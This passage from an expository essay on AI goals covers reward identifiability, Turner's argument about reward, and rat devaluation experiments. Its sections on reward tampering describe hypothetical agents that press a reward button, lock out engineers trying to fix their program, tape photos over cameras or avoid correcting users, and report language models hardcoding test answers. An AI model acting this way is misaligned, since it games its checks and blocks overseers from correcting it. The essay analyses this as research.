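where c is the length of the extra code. As with the indicator function, a few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so each has a description length of at most K(π) + c, for a large enough c. If Ann's policy takes 10,000 bits and c is 50, no explanation is shorter than 9,950 bits, and the three bad ones need at most 10,050.

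The indicator function failed Kosoy's test because it was no shorter than the policy it copied. Here that doesn't count against it, because no explanation can be much shorter than the policy.

A gap of 100 bits could still matter, because a prior that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit would make the shorter explanation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. So the argument also depends on the intended pair, the one that matches people's judgements about Ann, being longer than the bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but offer it only as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair.

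Their main reason is that a reasonable pair has to contain the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy only has to record what people pay, but a reasonable pair also has to divide each price into what the item is worth to the buyer and what the digits added. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. When psychologists asked people what was rational in the Allais paradox, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore includes information about whoever is judging, which the policy does not contain.

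This is fairly convincing for people but less so for simple machines. If Ann were a program that looked two moves ahead and counted pieces, that description might be among the shortest. The choice between it and the bad pairs would then depend on a few bits of length, and perhaps on the programming language.

Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. If (p, R) fits Ann, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. If Ann seems to be trying to win and blundering, her moves fit equally well with trying to lose and succeeding. The two descriptions differ in length only by the few bits needed to write the minus signs, and which one is shorter can depend on the language. Even if someone found a reason to exclude all the pairs in the table, simplicity could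 not reliably distinguish what Ann wants from its opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity helps little. A penalty for computing time doesn't remove the bad pairs, because they can run almost as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the perfect and perverse pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it could still allow a bad pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all positions and the indicator function in the rest.

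Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case where the program behind someone's behaviour would show what she wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. She wants money if her program estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she is likely to be ahead, but she wants to flatter Bob if it estimates them from his manner and calls when she is likely to be behind. However, an observer can read the program this way only by knowing what its variables stand for.

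### The ambiguity that remains with a perfect planner

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem even when the agent makes no mistakes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumed optimal behaviour and found that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This selects a function, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the right one.

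Potential-based shaping produces many more candidates. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a history that starts in s₀, the discounted additions to the reward are −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …, and everything after the first term cancels. Every policy's total from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which leaves the best policy unchanged.

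We can try this on the robot with two rooms. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot earns 1 for each step it begins in the left room and 0 for each step it begins in the right. Suppose also that the left room has a potential of 0 and the right room has a potential of 10.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 1 | 1 |
| Left to right | 1 | 10 |
| Right to left | 0 | −10 |
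| Stay right | 0 | −1 |

Both functions describe a robot that should stay in the left room, even though the shaped one seems to favor going right. From the left room, staying forever is worth 10 under both. Moving right and staying there is worth 1 under the original and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 under the shaped version. Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from rescaling, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

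Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of agent reveal about their reward functions. A perfect agent reveals only which actions are best, so an observer can rate any other action as far worse or almost as good without contradicting anything the agent does.

A noisy agent's choices can reveal more about what it wants than a perfect agent's. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × the action's value), where β is a rationality parameter like the one in MEG. If such a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time, then e^(β × gap) = 4, where the gap is the difference in value between the two actions. Going to the cheese is therefore worth 1.39/β more to the mouse. A perfect mouse would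 always go to the cheese, which would show only that the gap is positive. If β is known, the policy determines the reward function except for potential-based shaping and changes that leave the average reward for each action the same.

### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Differences in scale or zero point are harmless in this sense.

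Potential-based shaping is also harmless in a new environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. But suppose an engineer infers the shaped function in the table and uses it to train a new robot with a discount factor of 0.5. Staying on the left is now worth 2, while going right permanently is worth 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9. The new robot therefore leaves the room that the original robot wanted to be in, even though staying would still have been better under the original function, by 2 to 1.

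Knowing only the average reward of an action can lead to bad choices once the environment changes. Suppose a vending machine has one button that gives coffee or tea with equal probability, and another that gives water. A customer always presses the first button. Water is worth 0.2 to her, and either coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, or the reverse. The first button is worth 0.5 on average in both cases, so her choices won't show which drink she prefers, however many times she visits. An engineer then repairs the machine so that the first button always gives coffee. She should keep pressing it if she likes coffee, but switch to water if she likes tea.

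Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version. Suppose some actions have different results in the old environment and the new one. Whatever average rewards we pick for those actions in the new environment, some reward function assigns them and still fits the agent's behaviour in the old environment as well as the true reward function does. The proof requires that reward can depend on where an action leads. If reward depends only on the state and the action, the values of coffee and tea can't be swapped in this way. But then a customer would get the same reward from pressing the button whichever drink came out, which is a strange assumption.

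Researchers can also remove the ambiguity by making an assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how behaviour identifies the reward function exactly if, in every state, some known policy has an average reward of zero. An economist might assume, for example, that doing nothing is always worth zero. If we assume this about staying put in the two-room house, the only function that fits the original robot gives 9 for moving left, −9 for moving right and 0 for staying. But this isn't the original function, which gave 1 for staying on the left.

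### Assuming one kind of mistake

Many methods deal with mistakes by assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The parameter β sets how strongly the planner favors better actions, and requiring it to be positive rules out the perverse planner, which favors worse ones. Under this assumption, if Ann loses every game, she must want to lose.

The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Dan wants to save money and plans every Monday to cook on Friday, but orders a takeaway on 50 Fridays out of 52. With β set to 1, the observer concludes that Dan values a takeaway log 25 (about 3.2) more than cooking. Another year of the same choices would make the observer more confident. A planner that gives too much weight to immediate pleasure would explain the same choices and be consistent with Dan's wish to save.

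Researchers have built planners of this kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes models of agents that discount the future inconsistently and of agents that dislike risk. It also cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong planners led to large errors in the inferred reward and better planners reduced them. But Skalse and Abate expect every practical model to be wrong somewhere because human choice is so complicated.

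A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), examines how much a slightly wrong planner matters. Suppose an agent's real planner is g, but the observer assumes it is f. If the true reward function is R₂, the observer will infer some R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂). The main requirement for f to be robust to this error is that R₁ and R₂ are always close.

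Numerical closeness doesn't show whether two reward functions rank policies alike. R and 100R rank all policies in the same order, though their values are far apart, while 0.001R and −0.001R have similar values and opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that equals zero exactly when two functions rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the reward function. Because their definition requires R₁ and R₂ to be close for every reward function under consideration, this result concerns what can be guaranteed and doesn't establish how often an observer would go badly wrong in practice.

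An error in β alone is much less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a closely related noisy agent whose policy depends on the reward function only through its product with β. An observer who uses the wrong β recovers the right function on the wrong scale. The agent's behaviour is then suboptimal under the observer's model, by an amount that grows at most with the square of the relative error in β. But the analysis assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the agent's behaviour in every environment. It therefore covers someone who is slightly confused about her task or more erratic than expected, but not the perverse planner, whose behaviour could only be explained by the opposite reward function.

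*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two ways an inference can fail. A statistical failure occurs when the observer's model isn't flexible enough to represent the agent's policy or the values of its actions, and a larger neural network may fix it. A behavioural failure occurs when the agent doesn't choose in the way the model assumes. The method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's. Dan's takeaways are an example of behavioural failure, since a larger network would fit his choices more closely without giving a more accurate account of what he wants.

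### Watching the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer change the environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is worth a little too, and the agent passes through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the route. The observer can test which explanation is right by moving the walls. If the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, the observer learns that y is valuable and roughly how valuable.

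With complete control over the environment, the observer can recover the reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from its scale and zero point. The method has two stages:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states, keep the winners, and repeat until one best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is close to indifferent.

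One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 27 experiments would be enough. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a 10 by 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze, the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

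This method assumes that the agent always behaves optimally and values the same states in every environment. Suppose a mouse can't see red doors and so never goes through one in any maze. The observer will conclude that it dislikes them. If its mistakes vary from maze to maze, there may be no reward function that fits all the experiments except a constant one, which always fits. The observer would then know that the assumption of optimal behavior was wrong, but not what the mouse wanted.

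*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, extends the approach to noisy agents. It shows that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, identifies its reward function up to a constant. The result still requires the agent to be noisy in one specified way. When the planner is completely unknown, adding environments doesn't identify the reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Ann would do in every position.

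### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about wants or rationality that no observation of behaviour could establish. People make them all the time. If Ann groans when her nephew takes her queen, most people will infer that she didn't mean to lose it. They are assuming that a groan signals regret, but someone defending the perverse planner could say that she groans when she gets what she wants. Because people often agree about each other's mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of these assumptions, though nobody has a complete list.

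We might be able to learn the planner from cases where we already know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour and simplicity aren't enough. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards, then training a model to infer rewards from behaviour. Earlier researchers used the same kind of information to estimate how skilled a driver was, given that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. For Ann, we could offer £1,000 for each win and see how she plays. If she still loses every game, she is probably a poor player.

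This too relies on a normative assumption, though a plausible one, that Ann wants the £1,000 more than she wants to spare her nephew. It also assumes that she makes the same kinds of mistakes with and without money at stake. Even when these assumptions hold, learning a planner can be difficult. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical problems, according to Skalse and Abate.

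People base their shared assumptions about mistakes on long experience with other people, and an AI system may fail in ways that no person does. The obvious candidate for such a system's known reward is the one its developers used in training. But an observer can use that reward to infer how the system chooses only if the system wants what its training rewarded.

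## The reward signal must be separated from the goal

Suppose engineers train a robot to tidy a playroom. They write a program that gives 1 point for each step that ends with no toys on the floor, and a training algorithm uses the points to adjust the neural network that controls the robot. The word "reward" can mean the program, which is the engineers' attempt to specify what they want, or the points, which change the network during training. It can also mean whatever the finished robot tries to bring about, as it does in inverse reinforcement learning. These can differ from each other and from what the engineers want. The program gives a point when the toys are under the rug, a faulty sensor can make it give one when toys cover the floor, and the finished robot might be trying to clear the floor, hide the toys or collect points.

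Even the program may not state exactly what the engineers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. For example, an engineer who adds a point for walking towards a toy does so only to help the robot learn faster. Potential-based shaping adds such rewards on purpose, and in the house with two rooms it gave a reward of 10 for entering the room the robot was supposed to stay out of.

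### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that people had misunderstood what reward does in reinforcement learning. They had confused it with the system's goal, assuming that a system trained this way would try to get as much reward as possible if it became clever enough.

In a simple policy-gradient algorithm, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the network's weights θ change as follows after the robot takes action a in situation s:

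Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here r is the reward that followed, α is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and the last term is the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s. A positive r therefore makes the robot more likely to do the same thing in similar situations. The network doesn't need to receive r as an input, and the formula is the same whether or not the network has any concept of reward.

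In Turner's example, a person trains a robot to throw away rubbish by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. We can train the playroom robot the same way. When it picks up a toy, its network is mostly processing information about toys and the toy box, so the update strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again and less likely to pick up toys. A robot that cares about clear floors therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as someone who cares about her family has a reason to refuse a drug she knows she would enjoy.

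*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states a system acts to reach from the measure of its success. It points out that a system can keep acting after training stops, when it no longer learns. A deployed robot still chooses actions, but reward points no longer change how it chooses them. People never stop learning, so they learn and act at the same time.

Turner defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The definition doesn't require the system to represent reward explicitly.

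He also considered two reasons for expecting such systems. Textbook theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, even if the reward is on the other side of the world. But a system that learns from experience gets this guarantee only if it keeps trying every action. A robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. And a system that never presses its reward button never gets an update that favours pressing it.

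The other reason is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that evolution selected people's ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people don't try to leave as many as they can. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a point exactly when the floor is clear, training favours a robot that wants clear floors just as strongly as one that wants points. (When a system learns to pursue such an accompaniment in place of what its designers wanted, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.)

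### Replies to Turner

Turner restricted the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. It doesn't cover AIXI, which chooses its actions by predicting which will bring the most reward, so reward is its aim by construction. One critic thought that whether a system aims at reward would depend on its design and several other factors, and that a yes-or-no question was unhelpful. Another proposed asking separately what the training algorithm optimises and what the trained policy optimises. The algorithm can push towards higher reward while the policy it produces aims at something else.

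A more serious difficulty is that broad training could teach a system to care about reward. A robot that only tidies playrooms could learn to care about toys. But if a system trains on mazes, sonnets and tax returns, reward is the one thing the tasks have in common. Every task could then strengthen computations about reward, while only mazes would strengthen computations about mazes. Turner raised this possibility himself in 2022, but replied that such training selects equally strongly for a system that simply does each task.

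Turner had also argued that a system couldn't come to want reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was, just as people value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. In 2025 he withdrew this argument for language models, which learn about reinforcement learning from text before they are trained with it. If a model already has thoughts such as "this answer should score well", the algorithm can strengthen them. The model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward, and behave accordingly. Turner considered reward optimisers more likely than he had in 2022, but he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce one spontaneously.

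The replies therefore weaken Turner's prediction much more than his logical point. The definition of reward still doesn't make it a system's aim, and whether it becomes the aim depends on the training.

### Three designs and a button

Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by designing an agent that explicitly calculates which plan is best. They then have to decide which reward function the calculation should use. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that can interfere with the process that produces their reward. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Θₜ the settings of the reward program at that step. At step k, an agent could choose its actions to maximise the expected value of either of these sums over the remaining steps:

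- Future reward: the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- Future states judged by the present reward function: the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The two formulas differ by one subscript. In the first, the agent counts whatever points the program will give, even after someone has changed the program. In the second, the agent judges every future using the program as it is today.

Daniel Dewey proposed another design in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His observation-utility agent has a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, and uses no reward signal.

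Suppose the playroom robot has ten steps left. A child drops a toy at every step, and the robot can clear the floor in one step. The program gives 1 point for each step that ends with a clear floor. A button on the wall makes the program give the maximum of 10 points at every later step, whatever the floor looks like. Pressing the button takes one step that the robot could have spent tidying.

| Design | Value of tidying for ten steps | Value of pressing the button first |
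|---|---|---|
| Maximises future reward | 10 | 90 |
| Uses the present reward function, and expects its later self to use the new one | 10 | 0 to 9 |
| Uses the present reward function, and plans as if its later self will too | 10 | 9 |
| Dewey's agent, with 1 unit of utility whenever its camera shows a clear floor | 10 | 9 |

Only the agent that maximises future reward presses the button. The second row contains a range because every action will earn 10 points after the change, so the robot will then have no reason to tidy. If it stops tidying, no step ends with a clear floor.

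The two agents that use the present reward function behave differently when someone else reaches for the button. Suppose the robot can spend one step locking a cover over the button. If it expects its later self to stop tidying once the button is pressed, locking the cover is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth at most 1, so it locks the cover. It would also lock out an engineer who had come to correct a mistake in the program. The robot that plans as if nothing will change has no reason to lock the cover, so it leaves the button alone and lets other people press it.

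Everitt and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot visits a user, the user corrects the program. The robot can also change the program's settings itself. The agent that maximises future reward changes them so that rocks and diamonds both give reward, then collects both. The agent that foresees that a correction would change its goal avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores this possibility neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up gathering diamonds.

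These results assume, among other things, that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the program, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* calls any agent that judges plans by its current utility function an "observation-utility agent", and Dewey's agent behaves like one in the button case. But an agent whose utility function is defined over observations can still score well by faking what it observes. Suppose tidying works only half the time, and the robot can use a step to tape a photograph of a clear floor over its camera. Tidying is then worth 5 and the photograph 9, so the robot tapes up the photograph.

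The designers could respond by using the rest of the history, which includes the act of taping, and giving no utility to anything after the taping. Everitt and colleagues describe the extreme case. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function over histories that gives reward only while the robot follows that policy. This is the indicator function again, used here to protect against tampering, and they acknowledge that it would usually be easier to install the policy directly.

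Dewey's framework also allows an agent to be uncertain about its utility function and learn more about it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes such an agent as trying to optimise the world according to a true utility function it doesn't know. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward directly, and is named after experiments with electrodes in rats' brains.) Pressing the button doesn't change which function is true, so this agent gains nothing from it. Everitt and colleagues put a version of this agent in the rocks-and-diamonds world, where it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to gather.

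An observer can't identify tampering from behaviour alone. Everitt and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP doesn't mark any part of the world as the reward function. Someone who thought the button was just another object in the playroom would conclude that the first robot likes pressing buttons. They would need to know what the button is connected to before they could describe the robot as cheating.

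### What reward over states can express

All these designs assume the engineers can express what they want as a reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked when this is possible. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice defines the task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures the task if every acceptable policy earns the most reward possible from the starting state and every other policy earns less. Alice must use a Markov reward, which can depend on the present state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

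Suppose Alice wants a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, and doesn't mind which of the four it chooses. No Markov reward captures this task. This is easiest to see if the robot may start on any square. If "always left" and "always up" both earn the most reward from every square, then left and up are both best moves on every square. A robot that alternates between them therefore earns just as much, even though it keeps changing direction.

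This is compatible with the earlier result that any single policy is optimal for some reward function. Alice can reward moving left and get a robot that always moves left. But she can't let Bob choose the direction and also require him to stick to it. She could solve the problem by adding the robot's last move to the state and rewarding it for repeating that move, but the state would then contain part of the history.

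Tasks with no suitable reward function aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that produces a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Even when a task has a suitable reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single function that works in all of them.

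*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. This helps a designer who wants to specify a task through rewards. But it makes rewards less useful for separating goals from other behaviour, because they no longer exclude any set of deterministic policies.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find exactly what the hypothesis requires. They started from preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. They were dissatisfied with defining a goal as a set of policies, because that would leave an intelligent agent little to do except carry out the policy.

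If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function u represents them. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises u:

r = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step)

When we add these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history. The hypothesis is therefore trivially true if reward can depend on everything that has happened. But calculating such a reward may require remembering the entire past, and the definition also allows the indicator function.

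A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be an experience that comes first, and let A and B be two ways for things to continue. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. An earlier experience can make the difference between A and B matter less, but it can't create a difference or reverse one. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h.

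Alice's task breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be a single move up and B a single move left. On their own they are equally good, so the right-hand side is zero. After an initial move left, B continues in the same direction and A doesn't, so the left-hand side is not zero. The musician who wants to play a song from start to finish has the same problem, since the last verse may be worth playing only if he has played the others. A Markov reward can express both goals if the state records enough of what has happened.

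*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the symbols of a language. On this view, a table of rewards is only a way of writing a goal down. A reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies how rewards combine into a total and which preference between policies the totals represent. Two reward functions can then have the same meaning even if their numbers differ.

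### Instrumental reward functions

Kosoy proposed that an instrumental reward function can depend on the past only to the extent that the past affects what the system may observe later. If two histories leave the system with the same prospects whatever it does next, they must get the same reward.

In the house with two rooms, what the robot can go on to see depends only on which room it is in now, not on whether it has just switched rooms. An instrumental reward function therefore can't reward it for switching. As before, always switching is optimal only if both rooms have the same value.

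This restriction probably doesn't escape triviality in general. If the robot can read an odometer on its wheels, two histories with different numbers of switches lead to different observations, and a reward for switching becomes instrumental. If every action leaves a readable record, no two histories leave the same prospects, so every function over histories qualifies, including the indicator function. The restriction excludes the most functions in a world where past actions leave no record, and it needs a separate rule against constant functions.

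### Whether trained models pursue their score

The evidence from current AI systems is hard to interpret partly because "reward hacking" has two meanings. It can mean finding an unintended way to satisfy the program, as when a robot pushes toys under the rug. It can also mean trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program. By 2025 the first kind was common in language models. When asked to write a function that passes a set of tests, some models wrote the expected answers into the code.

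One critic of Turner took the writing of test answers into code as proof that language models optimise reward. Turner replied that his predictions had been about a different phenomenon. A model that wanted reward might well write the answers into the code, but so might a model that had merely learned to make tests pass. The two models would behave differently only when passing the tests and getting the reward required different actions.

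An experiment at Anthropic came closer to separating the reward signal from the goal. Researchers tried to lead a model in stages from milder gaming to changing its own reward function. The model changed the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Since it had the opportunity, this is evidence against a strong general desire for reward. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking as a whole, because a model can also pursue reward without tampering, by doing whatever it expects to score well.

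Researchers often look for motives in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Suppose a model writes, "To get a higher reward, I should do this." It may want the reward for its own sake, or as a means to something else. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating language it learned from texts about AI. The reasoning can show what the model was paying attention to, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

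In 2025 Turner described a result that would count against his prediction. Researchers would give a trained model clear choices between getting more reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting more reward. The model would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal. Researchers must not have told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so. A stricter version would also rule out that the model was imitating stories about misbehaving AI, for instance by training it on text that never mentions AI. A model that met all these conditions might still want reward only as a means to something else, since it would make the same choices either way.

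## The goal must be a cause of the behaviour

Turner's experiment would separate the reward from the finished task, which usually come together, and show which one a model's actions follow. The same idea supports a more general account of goals, in which a system has a goal if its behaviour depends on its consequences, so that the actions change when the consequences do. The twitching robot fails this test because it would twitch exactly as before if someone connected its motors to a door or a fire alarm.

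Psychologists were testing rats in this way long before AI researchers took up the idea.

### A rat that goes off its food

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever that delivers food. It might press because it expects food and wants it. Or past rewards might have linked the lever to pressing, so that the rat presses whenever it sees the lever, whatever it now wants. Both explanations predict the same behaviour during training, but their predictions differ if the experimenter makes the food unattractive and then returns the rat to the lever. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

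Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments of this kind:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type of food that didn't depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session.
2. The experimental group acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for. The control group acquired an aversion to the free food.
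3. Both groups went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

In both experiments, the rats that had developed an aversion to the food they used to work for pressed less. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats developed this aversion because an injection of lithium chloride made them ill after they ate sucrose pellets.

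If the lever had kept delivering food, the rats could have learned directly that pressing now produced something unpleasant. Without food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is disgusting. The control rats had also lost their taste for a food, so a general effect of the illness can't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

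An experimenter could write an indicator function for each rat after the test. But the hypothesis that the rats pressed to get a particular food made it possible to predict which of them would slow down, and a record of their training did not.

The effect works in the other direction too. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes thirsty rats that learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution, before they needed salt. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than the others, even though the lever now delivered nothing.

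Dolan and Dayan set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit depends on past rewards, regardless of the outcome's present value. Experimenters can test the first condition by making food equally available whether or not a rat presses a lever. A goal-directed rat then presses less, because pressing no longer gains it anything.

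Dolan and Dayan connect the distinction to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based system uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict where a series of actions would lead, then evaluates the result. A model-free system relies on how well actions have turned out before, which is quicker but makes its behaviour slow to change. The two kinds of control also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain goal-directed even after long training, while rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum form habits early. The same pressing can therefore have either cause, and an observer who watched only the training sessions could not tell which.

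### What a failed test shows

If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it now dislikes, no goal seems to be causing the pressing. But concluding that a goal is absent is riskier than concluding that one is present.

Psychologists have long held that enough practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. There is evidence for this in animals, although Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported otherwise. The effect has been hard to produce in people. In a well-known experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they were full. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. Three later studies failed to replicate the difference. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018),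 in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to induce habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three more experiments, in which people with three days of practice adjusted as much as less practised people when pressing stopped earning rewards.

Some participants in the snack experiments did keep pressing after only a day of training, and the experimenters suggested that they had formed habits very quickly. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) proposed instead that these people still wanted the snack. They knew nobody would make them eat it during the test, so they might have been saving it for later, or pressing because they thought a high total would look good. The researchers repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food. After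 training, they changed the rule so that an outcome that had earned participants money cost them money. Length of training again made no difference, and far fewer people seemed to be pressing out of habit. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the new rule. In the data from two earlier studies, habit-like pressing was also more common where the snack had kept its appeal.

To devalue what a system wants, an experimenter needs a fairly good idea of what that is. A system that ignores the change may have a different goal, which the change didn't affect. This is a serious limitation if the system is an AI whose goals are unknown.

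The system also has to know about the change. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever (or the reverse), to get sugar solution. One group received the injection immediately after drinking and the other six hours later, too late to create an aversion. The next day, with no solution available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test also performed the first action less. Apparently the rats had to find out that the sugar now disgusted them before the aversion affected an action two steps away from it.

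### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises the causal view. It defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

To state this precisely, they use a causal model with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse goes. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which records the rule that determines its value. The mechanism variable for the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy.

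Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability p and slips the other way with probability 1 − p. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. At first p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter can then change the ice, the location of the cheese, or both:

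| p | q | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
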